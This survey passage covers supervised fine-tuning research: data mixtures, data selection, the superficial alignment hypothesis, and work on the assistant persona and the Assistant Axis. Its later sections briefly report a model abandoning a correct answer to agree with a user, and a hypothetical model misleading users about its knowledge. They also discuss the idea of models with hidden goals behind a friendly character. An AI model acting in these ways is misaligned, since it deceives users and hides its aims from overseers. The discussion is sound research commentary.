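*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe for a 106-billion-parameter base model that uses 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets. The team used only the datasets' existing replies, unchanged, many of them from open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. They report the mixture both by example and by the number of tokens that count toward the loss. General tool use makes up 39.6% of the examples but 14.2% of the tokens, while mathematics and long programming sessions together make up 18.8% of the examples and 49.1% of the tokens. Since the usual loss is an average over tokens, the token shares are closer to how training is divided among subjects. The Olmo 3 shares above count examples, so they probably understate any subject with long replies.

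The results of their search for test questions in the training data depended heavily on the method. After a quick check that sampled about 20 phrases per question, they removed 3,529 examples, nearly all from one synthetic dataset about using a computer terminal. For mathematics and science, they checked every 8-gram and also searched by meaning, then reviewed the closest matches by hand. This turned up 68 more matches, mostly problems from a 2024 mathematics competition copied word for word or lightly reformatted. They removed 658 examples to be safe.

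Chang and colleagues reject the idea that SFT is only preparation for reinforcement learning. After SFT alone, their model scored 90.8% on the 2025 edition of that competition, while the finished chat model released by the base model's developer scored 84.2%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, their model scored 68.2% and the developer's scored 73.9%. SFT with three passes over 27 billion counted tokens can evidently do more than teach a format, although many of those tokens were reasoning written by models trained with reinforcement learning.

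Small models are also fine-tuned on millions of examples. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 2.3 million for a model with 3 billion parameters, and the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) reports about 3.16 million for one with 0.3 billion. *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, used 22.2 million. A quarter of the Jais 3 tokens were replayed from an earlier stage of training to protect the models' general abilities. All of these datasets are far larger than LIMA, a well-known dataset of 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

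### What predicts a useful dataset

Comparing models trained with different recipes doesn't tell us much about why one dataset works better than another, because the base models and training settings also differ. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) controlled more of these differences in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*. They fine-tuned twelve base models of about 7 billion parameters, four each for English, Chinese and Japanese, on ten English datasets. They varied the dataset, its size and the training method to produce 1,070 fine-tuned models, most trained on only 1,000 examples.

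Alpaca and UltraChat improved most scores for most models. FLAN lowered most scores, except on a question-answering test that resembles part of its contents. LIMA's examples were carefully selected, but they gave smaller gains than Alpaca or UltraChat. The base model's perplexity on the data before fine-tuning was the best predictor of improvement.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

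perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) )

The reply "No." in the earlier example had an average loss of 0.77, so its perplexity is about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 2.2 tokens. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction.

For many tests and models, the lower a dataset's perplexity, the more the model improved after training on it. Perplexity predicted gains better than the length of the examples or how closely their subject matter resembled the test. This suggests that SFT works best on text the model can already nearly produce. It also fits the evidence that training a model on its own output disturbs its existing abilities less than training it on text from other sources.

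The rule can't hold at very low perplexity, though, because a model that already predicted a dataset perfectly would have nothing to learn from it. And with only ten datasets, some other property that the low-perplexity ones share could be responsible. For instance, Alpaca and UltraChat consist of replies by chat models, while FLAN consists largely of terse answers from research datasets. Perplexity is still worth checking because measuring it takes one pass over the data and no training.

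A stronger teacher is not always a better one. Ettinger and colleagues found that after Olmo 3 Think, the reasoning version of their model, had been through SFT, a further round on reasoning by the capable Qwen3 32B made it worse. They got some use out of the same replies by pairing each with a much worse one for preference training.

Harada and colleagues also examined where in the network fine-tuning changes the model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Fine-tuning changed the parameters most in the upper layers, but the size of the change was most closely related to the improvement in accuracy about 60% of the way up. From around the same depth, the model's internal representations of the training text varied in more independent ways than before fine-tuning. They propose that developers could save effort by updating only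 the middle layers. The evidence so far is a correlation, and testing the proposal would require training only those layers and checking whether accuracy still improves as much.

The base model mattered more than the fine-tuning data. When the researchers mapped 757 of the fine-tuned models by the probabilities each assigned to a fixed set of test texts, the models clustered by base model and only weakly by fine-tuning data.

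Harada and colleagues saw no consistent advantage in accuracy from training on 20,000 examples rather than 1,000. The Tülu 3 team, by contrast, trained on between 5% and 100% of their mixture and got the best average score from using all of it, with large gains in school mathematics but a decline on TruthfulQA. The results probably differ because of variety. Harada and colleagues enlarged one dataset at a time, so the added examples were similar to those already there, whereas a larger sample of a broad mixture contains more examples of every skill, including rare ones.

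### Choosing by score or at random

Researchers have proposed many methods for finding the examples that might teach a model more than others. These methods score each example for quality, difficulty or expected usefulness and keep the best, but it is very hard to do better than choosing examples at random.

*Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested a range of methods for selecting training data, using each to pick 10,000 examples from large, varied pools to fine-tune two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. No method consistently beat random selection by more than 1%, and most results fell within the range of results from five random draws. *Chasing Random* (2024) reports that selection methods that did well in one setup often failed in another, and that scoring the data often took more computation than training on all of it.

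Two papers from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Rethinking Data Selection* compares five ways of selecting data by difficulty and finds that random selection is competitive throughout and often the best. Training on half the data gave nearly the same accuracy as training on all of it. For *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, researchers scored 62,562 worked solutions by how well structured the reasoning was. They predicted that the top 15,607 would beat a random sample of the same size by more than two points. The top-scored set reached 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random sample and 69.5 for the full collection.

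A random draw does well because it keeps the variety of the pool. Ranking by a single score tends to pick many examples of the same type, which gives the model little practice with anything else. Random choice also benefits from earlier work on the pool. A random tenth of the Olmo 3 mixture would be a sensible dataset, unlike a random tenth of the internet, because someone has already removed the broken programs and the requests for pictures.

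Selecting examples does sometimes help. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) used pools of millions of examples and found that many selection methods did worse than random choice, but one did better even after accounting for the computing it needed. That method uses a model's internal representations to find examples similar to the tasks the developer cares about. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a search over recipes that combine several selection steps. For three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, the resulting subsets beat training on the full pool by 1.8 to 3.7 points on reasoning tests, and beat the best alternative by 0.9 to 2.9. A developer has to weigh these gains against the effort of the search, which a single random draw avoids.

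Selecting training data is promising for conversations because their quality varies so much. Scoring each turn separately can't reveal that the topic has drifted, so Li and colleagues propose a method that scores whole dialogues. It groups them into 1,000 clusters according to what the users asked, and keeps half of each cluster while avoiding near-duplicates. A language model then checks whether the replies in each remaining dialogue stick to the people, places and things the user mentioned while also adding new ones. It also checks whether the form of the replies suits the request, such as steps for someone who asks how to do something. The method then selects the best dialogues from each cluster in proportion to the cluster's original size, up to a total of 10,000, which preserves the variety that a simple ranking would lose.

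Li and colleagues fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on dialogues chosen this way from a general corpus. Across twelve measures on three tests, their method had an average rank of 1.25 out of ten with each model, far ahead of random selection, which averaged 6.92 and 5.58. The ranks exaggerate small differences in score. On one test, a model judge gave the fine-tuned Llama model 8.16 out of 10 with their selection, 8.00 with random dialogues, 8.09 with all the data and 8.04 with no further training. On another, neither model's judge scores rose above those of the original, and the Qwen model's fell. Both models had already been instruction-tuned, so these results are weak evidence about which dialogues would best turn a base model into an assistant.

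### What stays unlearned

Models don't learn every demonstration they are trained on, even when the demonstrations are well chosen. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models until the loss stopped improving, then tested them on their own training data. Across ten datasets, the models failed to learn an average of 15.3% of the items.

Free-form replies are hard to mark automatically, so Xue and colleagues turned each one into a multiple-choice question. In their example, the training reply describes deep learning as a machine-learning method based on neural networks. The question lists this description with three others, such as that deep learning is a rule-based system. The model answered each question five times, and they counted an item as unlearned if fewer than 20% of its answers were correct, meaning all five were wrong.

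This is an odd way to test SFT, because the models were trained to write replies, not to choose among options. A model might recognise the right statement without being able to produce it, or produce it reliably but fail on the multiple-choice format. A model can also pass by guessing, since one that picked at random among four options would be right at least once in five attempts about 76% of the time. For an open-ended request, such as a poem, there may be no single correct option. Xue and colleagues don't discuss this conversion among their limitations. These problems could make the 15% failure rate on this quiz too high or too low, so it is only a rough guide to how much of the data the models failed to learn.

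They trace the failures to five causes, and tried a remedy for each:

1. The base model lacks knowledge that the demonstration depends on. The researchers gathered documents about the missing facts, mixed them with general text and continued pre-training before repeating SFT. Accuracy on medical, legal and financial tests rose by between 9.4 and 14.1 points.
2. The base model already gives high probability to a different answer. The same treatment raised accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points on four tests of science, common sense and medicine.
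3. Demonstrations contradict one another. Keeping conflicting examples out of the same training batch added 2.5 to 2.9 points.
4. Later examples overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. Shuffling the data and repeating examples from subsets where accuracy had dropped added 1.2 to 1.5 points.
5. Rare or complicated patterns get too little training. Adding epochs until the model stopped improving on held-out data added 1.8 to 1.9 points.

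A remedy can work even if the proposed cause is wrong. Medical documents would probably help with a medical test whether or not missing knowledge had caused the failures, and shuffling is good practice anyway. The comparison for the first cause is more informative, because continued pre-training on documents about the subject made a large difference to items that depended on missing knowledge, while extra epochs of SFT on the same demonstrations made little.

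## How much fine-tuning teaches and how much was already there

Extra SFT does little for a model that lacks the facts its demonstrations depend on. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made a much broader claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis ("alignment" here means training a base model to behave as an assistant). It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and abilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. A base model can continue text in the style of an encyclopaedia, a forum argument or an exam paper. If the hypothesis is right, SFT just makes it consistently use the style of a helpful answer, and a small number of examples should be enough.

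### LIMA's thousand examples

To test the idea, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and replies. They took 400 from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of research tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The prompts were varied, but the replies all had roughly the tone of a helpful assistant. To keep the tone consistent, the researchers left out Stack Exchange answers written in the first person and changed "This article" at the start of wikiHow pages to "The following answer".

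Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies to 300 test prompts with those of other models, choosing the better reply or neither. They rated LIMA's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and preferred GPT-4's in the other 57%. LIMA's reply was rated at least as good as Claude's in 46% of cases, Bard's in 58%, and in 65% that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on the 52,000 Alpaca examples. Using GPT-4 as the judge gave similar results. It agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, and they agreed with each other 82% of the time.

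Some smaller experiments also fit the hypothesis. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness. LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no long conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test chats. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and trained it again, it failed on 1 of 46. Zhou and colleagues argue that 30 dialogues could hardly have taught the model to converse, so it must have had the ability already.

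None of these tests had set right answers. The judges chose the reply they thought better, so a wrong reply could win. In one published sample, LIMA's reply has Buzz Aldrin stepping onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong, although an earlier reply in the same conversation credited Armstrong with the first step. When Harada and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models, LIMA's examples helped less than Alpaca's on the benchmarks they used. The LIMA experiment is good evidence that a strong base model needs few examples to learn an assistant's style, but it provides much less evidence about knowledge and ability.

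### Leaving parts of SFT out

If SFT mainly reveals what a model can already do, some parts of it should be unnecessary. The most extreme test is to skip the training entirely.

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues measured how far a chat model's choices differ from its base model's. They had Llama 2 Chat write replies by always taking its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked where it ranked the chat model's token. Across 1,000 prompts, the base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The rest were often words that set the tone or introduce a refusal, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In one example, the base model also ranked the answer, "Chihuahua", first. The two models differed most at the start of a reply. Llama 2 Chat was trained with reinforcement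 learning as well as SFT, but two models trained with SFT alone showed much the same pattern.

This count makes the models look more alike than they are. The base model is given the chat model's words at every position, so it never has to start the answer or recover from its own bad start. A few tokens can also matter more than all the others. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, point out that a weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, yet working out which of its other moves to change, and how, could still be very hard.

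Lin, Ravichander and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour from base models with a prompt called URIAL. The prompt is the same for every question and contains general instructions and three example exchanges, totalling 1,011 tokens. The example replies restate the question, give a numbered list and end with a friendly summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored the models' replies out of 5 for qualities such as helpfulness, factuality and safety. Mistral 7B averaged 4.63 with the prompt, compared with 4.44 for its official SFT version. Llama 2 70B averaged 4.74 with the prompt, compared with 4.67 for its chat version. Llama 2 7B averaged 4.33, below its chat version's 4.47 but far above the 2.90 it got with a plain template without examples.

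Lin, Ravichander and colleagues concluded that SFT and reinforcement learning may matter less when the base model is strong. However, *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* reports that URIAL does worse than fine-tuning on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended replies, especially with more capable base models. Lin and colleagues also found that the open models they tested, including those using URIAL, were weak at programming and mathematics, and thought these skills might still need training.

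A less drastic test keeps the training but removes the user's turn from every example conversation. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) calls this Response Tuning. The model could learn what an assistant's replies look like, but had no examples of how a reply relates to a request. During testing, it received users' requests as usual. Human raters found 84% of replies acceptable from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way, and 90% from a 9-billion-parameter one. A model judge preferred these replies to those of ordinarily fine-tuned versions 38% of the time for the smaller model and 40% for the larger, where 50% would mean the two were equally good.

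An and colleagues also trained models on 1,000 ordinary replies mixed with 100 to 500 refusals, again without the requests. These models refused harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on refusals paired with their requests, though they needed more examples. The refusals explained what was wrong with the requests, so they still contained information about the missing text.

Including the prompts in training did help the model follow detailed instructions. When an instruction contained several requirements, Llama 3.1 8B satisfied 77% of them after ordinary SFT and 69% after training on replies alone. For example, the model trained without prompts was asked for exam questions about thermodynamics, each followed by bracketed keywords separated by semicolons. It put the keywords before the questions and separated them with commas.

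Hewitt and colleagues, who independently tried the same method, suggest why it works. They gave base models an instruction and two replies, one written for it and one written for a different instruction. The Llama 2 base model assigned a higher probability to the right reply 80% of the time, about as often as a fine-tuned model. The base model already connects requests with suitable replies, but it gives even more probability to text that isn't a reply, such as another question. Training on any good replies makes replies in general more likely, and the model already favors those that suit the request.

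They then made the training worse on purpose. They fine-tuned base models on a single narrow task and compared each with the same base model fine-tuned on the LIMA examples. The table gives win rates on varied instructions, according to a model judge:

| Training | Llama 2 7B (%) | OLMo 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA replies without prompts | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics | 23.7 | 30.3 |
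| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

A model fine-tuned only on poems answered in prose when asked how the US states got their names. Some small habits from the fine-tuning data remained, such as the mathematics model's tendency to end a reply with four hash marks and a number. The exception was the chess model, which replied to nearly everything with a list of moves, perhaps because chess games begin in so few ways that it learned to start every reply as if it were a game.

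In their last experiment, Hewitt and colleagues used three handwritten rules instead of training. They multiplied the base model's probability for each token by a factor from the rules and rescaled the results to add up to 1. One rule made the reply more likely to end as it got longer, another discouraged repeated tokens, and the third changed the probabilities of 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts. These tokens included "I" and "We", which the base model often used to begin a needless refusal. Together, the rules raised Llama 2's win rate from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing any one of them lowered it to between 10% and 16%.

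A win rate of 24% against a small model trained on 1,000 examples is modest. These models follow instructions in the sense that they produce recognisable answers. One of the models trained on a single task invented a Colonel James Kent and said that Kentucky was named after him.

Base models might also follow instructions easily because their pre-training text included conversations with chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues chose the early OLMo model partly because its developers had not deliberately included instruction data, and the results were similar to those for Llama 2. But a collection of web text that large could still contain stray examples. Even without them, question-and-answer sites contain many requests followed by replies.

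### More examples, better answers

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from tasks where answers are right or wrong. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, programming, instruction following or questions that need several steps. Accuracy kept rising as they added examples, roughly following the power law

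P ∝ D^(1/b)

where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant for the model and task. If b were 4, for instance, doubling the accuracy would take 16 times as many examples. The returns diminish, but they don't stop after a few hundred examples, as they seem to with style. (The law must fail eventually, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

They also used GPT-4o to sort the wrong answers by type. Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. A developer who glanced at the replies after 100 examples might think the model needed no more training.

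One comparison used two copies of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples from LIMA and the other on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of new problems and the mathematics version 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared their replies using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version 0.24% of the time. On questions that needed several steps, GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model, so its preference for the less accurate one may be limited to certain subjects or ways of setting out an answer. But LIMA's original results rest on this kind of judgement, by people as well as by GPT-4.

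These results refute the idea that a few examples are enough for every task, but they don't show that the additional examples taught the model to do mathematics. In a test by An and colleagues, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly later model of the same size, solved 55.7% of the same set of problems with eight worked examples in its prompt, compared with the 46.5% that Raghavendra and colleagues got by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. The tests differed in other ways too, but the comparison makes it plausible that much of the improvement came from the model using an existing ability more reliably.

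Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment with recent news supports the same conclusion. They collected 100 events that happened after the model's training data ended. For each, they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and one that needed a further step, such as the name of that artist's father. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After fine-tuning on multi-step questions that contained no information about these events, it answered 32% correctly. The additional correct answers must have come from things the model already knew or from better guesses. They also report that fine-tuned models were better than base models at learning and using new facts, which suggests that SFT changes more than style.

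### What the output layer can do

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of a chat model's improvement is superficial. They defined this by where in the network a change takes place. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and a final matrix, W, turns h into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues left all the other layers of the Llama 2 base model unchanged and added a trainable correction, ΔW, to the last matrix:

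scores = (W + ΔW) h

Everything the model works out about the text is in h, so they reasoned that a change to W alone can alter its choice of words but not its understanding. They trained ΔW to make the base model's next-token probabilities match those of Llama 2 Chat, using the KL divergence between the two as the loss. The questions came from the same four datasets they used for testing. These are some of the results, in per cent:

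| Test | Base model | With new output layer | Chat model | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7 | 14.0 | 23.0 | 53 |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6 | 22.6 | 32.4 | 62 |
| TruthfulQA, 7B | 34 | 66 | 68 | 94 |
| TruthfulQA, 13B | 23 | 55 | 71 | 67 |
| Harmful replies, 7B | 66 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmful replies, 13B | 80 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Combining the two models' gains gives the paper's averages, 58% for mathematics and 78% for TruthfulQA. The new output layer stopped all the harmful replies, so refusing needed no change to the rest of the network. Much of chat models' improvement, though not all of it, therefore seems to come from their choice of words.

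One of their examples shows how word choice can improve a model's arithmetic. A customer buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model just added the three prices and answered $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost", as the chat model did, and correctly worked out $204, $160 and $330, but then added them up to $894. The chat model gave the correct total, $694. Starting in the chat model's style led the base model to set out the steps, which got it most of the way to the answer. Format can't be cleanly separated from ability when it improves the model's arithmetic in this way.

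In the same example, the base model would still have written an 8 where the chat model wrote a 6, even when given the chat model's own working. The URIAL paper counts changed tokens without weighing their importance, so this difference counts the same as "Thank".

The percentages depend on a debatable definition of "superficial". A correction to the output layer counts as superficial even though it contains about 131 million numbers for Llama 2 7B, while a tiny change in an earlier layer would count as deep. Chen and colleagues found that their method did better than URIAL and LIMA, but neither of those had been trained on questions from the tests. Llama 2 Chat had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures all of its post-training, not SFT alone. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), which studies models trained to reason at length, also argues that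 reasoning may be less superficial than earlier work suggested.

### When base models outscore chat models

If fine-tuning adds so little, a base model might do as well as a chat model when given a fair chance. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report that it can do far better. They gave each model 20 attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right, a measure called Pass@20. The table shows scores on school mathematics for four of their models, with no worked examples in the prompt and with eight:

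| Model | Base, none (%) | Tuned, none (%) | Base, eight (%) | Tuned, eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 56.7 | 61.9 | 73.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 97.7 | 67.0 | 96.2 | 97.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.8 | 58.2 | 95.4 | 91.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 98.9 | 67.6 | 97.9 | 95.8 |

Without worked examples, the base model outscored the tuned model in seven of the eight pairs that Munjal and colleagues list, often by about 30 points. They took this as a sign that tuned models rely on familiar prompts rather than reasoning, but the details of the method suggest a simpler explanation.

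The base models made 20 attempts, each starting with a different one of the 20 most likely first tokens and then taking the most probable token at every step. The tuned models also made 20 attempts, but sampled at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 1, a token that is half as likely as the best one is chosen half as often, but at 0.05 it is chosen only once for every 2²⁰ (about a million) times the best one is, so a tuned model's 20 attempts would have been nearly identical.

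This makes a large difference to Pass@20. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem in one attempt, 20 independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 1 − 0.7²⁰, or 99.9%, while 20 identical attempts leave it at 30%.

The tuned models also had to put their reasoning and answers into JSON, a strict data format, while the base models wrote freely and a small helper model extracted their answers. The tuned Kimi K2 scored only 67.6% on school mathematics but 94.2% on Math-500, a set of harder problems, so it could probably solve the easier ones too.

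The researchers also tested medical calculations. Base models again usually scored higher, but the results table for this test looks unreliable because two unrelated base models, SmolLM 3B and Llama 3 3B, have identical scores in six of the seven categories. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left a comparison using the same sampling method for future work, so their main result doesn't show that fine-tuning damages reasoning.

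The base models' scores show that a large base model can usually solve a school mathematics problem in at least one of 20 varied attempts. This supports the idea that the ability was there before fine-tuning, but someone who asks only once can't rely on it, and someone who gets 20 answers still has to work out which to believe. If SFT makes correct answers more dependable, whether it has taught a new ability depends on whether having an ability means succeeding sometimes or reliably.

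### Measuring what is missing

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, try to settle the argument by replacing "knowledge" and "abilities" with something we can measure. They define a task T as a range of inputs, with a probability for each, and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a score δ is the length of the shortest program P that reaches that score on average:

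C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

Solving 90% of school mathematics problems would presumably take a very long program, because it would have to understand English as well as do arithmetic. Now suppose the program can also use a language model whose parameters, θ, don't count towards its length. The shortest program that reaches the same score is then C(T_δ | θ), and the information the model contains about the task is

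I(T_δ; θ) = C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ)

In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks that are complex without a model need only a short program when a model is available.

No general method can find the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones, which give an upper limit on the shortest length. Some of their programs contain a prompt, some contain a LoRA adapter, and some contain training examples and fine-tune the model when they run. Evidence from prompts, small adapters and small datasets can therefore be compared by program length. The programs use the model to compress their text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so text that the model predicts well takes few bits. The reply "No." in the earlier example would take about 3.3 bits.

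The programs were very short. With only an empty prompt, the three base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, and one of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. A program of about 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Most of the experiments used versions of the models from the first stage of pre-training. For Olmo 3, this was before the developers mixed in instruction data, which weakens the objection that the base model had, in effect, already been fine-tuned.

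Some scores required much longer programs. For SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, the shortest program the researchers found that reached its best mathematics score was about 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of the whole model at the usual 16 bits per parameter. A shorter program may exist, but this result gives little evidence that the change was superficial.

They then repeated the search starting from post-trained models. The Olmo 3 7B base model had needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score and one of 25 million bits to reach its best instruction-following score. For the post-trained version, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either score, so the programs it needed were hundreds or thousands of times shorter. Post-training also raised the highest score the models could reach, from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics for SmolLM3.

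Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this as post-training making what the model learned in pre-training easier to access. But they acknowledge that part of the effect could come from the post-training data, which for both models included training examples from these two tests. The measure would show the same pattern even if post-training had taught the models something entirely new. Post-training stores what it teaches in the parameters, which the measure doesn't count as part of the program, so the program no longer has to contain that information.

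They also use their definition to answer earlier critics. Raghavendra and colleagues found that a few examples don't bring a model to its best performance, but the new hypothesis doesn't require them to, because it allows a different program length for every score. In reply to Chen and colleagues, they show that training only the output layer gives programs that are long and inaccurate, and they see no reason to restrict "superficial" to that layer. Harada and colleagues' finding that accuracy improved most with changes about 60% of the way up the network is another reason to doubt the restriction.

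The second reply is convincing, but the first succeeds by changing the claim. In LIMA, the hypothesis was about where knowledge and abilities come from, and it implied that a small dataset should be enough. The new version is only that short programs exist for many tasks. It sets no maximum program length or minimum performance, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues openly decline to choose one. This makes the hypothesis more precise in any particular case but much harder to refute in general.

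Length is also an odd measure of how much a program teaches, because it ignores the effort of finding the program and the computing needed to run it. A few kilobytes of code can learn to play strong chess from the rules alone by playing against itself for long enough, but that doesn't mean the computer could already play chess.

The two versions of the hypothesis conflict when a model learns new facts. The 100 news events that Raghavendra and colleagues collected would fit easily into 151 kilobytes. A program containing them could give a model knowledge that was absent from its pre-training data. According to LIMA's hypothesis, this almost never happens, yet the change would still count as superficial under the new definition.

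## The assistant character and the changes inside the network

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, later training selects a style that the model already had. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that it selects a character, with opinions and habits as well as a style. Each demonstration would then be evidence about who the assistant is, and a model could learn things from it that aren't stated in the text.

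### One character among many

A model that predicts text well has to keep track of the people in it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, had a Claude base model continue a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. The story ends with David giving her a lukewarm reference, which makes sense only in light of what each of them wants and knows. They call a simulated speaker a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the term as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.

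According to the persona selection model, a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems, and post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. The chat template sets up a dialogue in which the Assistant speaks next, and the language model writes what it predicts this character would say. Most of the evidence comes from chat models that had been through several stages of post-training, not SFT alone.

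Some of that evidence is behaviour that post-training probably didn't reward. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running vending machines, promised to deliver a customer's order in person and said it was wearing a blazer and tie. But people use phrases like "our ancestors" when they write about sugar, so a model could learn them without simulating a human speaker.

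A 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues is better evidence. They trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model saw no examples of Pangolin replying in German, but when they told it to respond as Pangolin, it applied the fact it had learned about the character and answered in German.

Other behaviour fits the theory less well. When a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that the sum was correct, answered that it was not, and then apologised and changed its answer. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was failing to portray a consistent character, as an actor might when given contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but the theory becomes hard to refute if any strange behaviour can be explained as a failure to portray the character consistently.

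### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chat model does. They describe several possibilities:

- The model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. They call this the shoggoth view, after an alien creature that people draw wearing a friendly mask.
- The model is like an operating system. It runs the simulation but wants nothing, so any goals belong to the characters.
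- The model contains a simple router that chooses which character to play. Suppose training rewards it for denying knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It might switch from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge ends in 2020, which would mislead the user although neither character lies.
- Another humanlike character plays the Assistant, like an actor, and may distort the part.

One of their experiments counts against the strictest operating system view, on which a chat model still only predicts text. They wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 a probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. They ended the message just before the result and had the model continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal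 probability.

The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text that wasn't the Assistant's. All the broader views are compatible with this. On the operating system view, for example, the Assistant's traits might have spread to the other characters. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right, and think that much longer post-training could give models more opportunity to learn goals that belong to no character.

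### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant inside three fully trained chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They worked with activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token, and proceeded in four steps:

1. They had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. Five prompts for each role and 240 questions gave 1,200 replies per role.
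2. A model judge removed replies that did not play the role. The researchers averaged the middle layer's activations over the rest, which gave them a vector for each role.
3. They calculated the direction along which these vectors varied most. In all three models it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The models' ordinary replies lay very close to the consultants' end.
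4. They subtracted the average role vector from the average activations for ordinary replies. The result is the Assistant Axis.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations while the models were writing, a technique called steering. When prompted to play an economist, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The researchers also limited how far the activations of Qwen and Llama could move from the Assistant's usual position. This cut harmful replies to role-playing prompts by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four benchmarks, although they chose the settings using the same tests.

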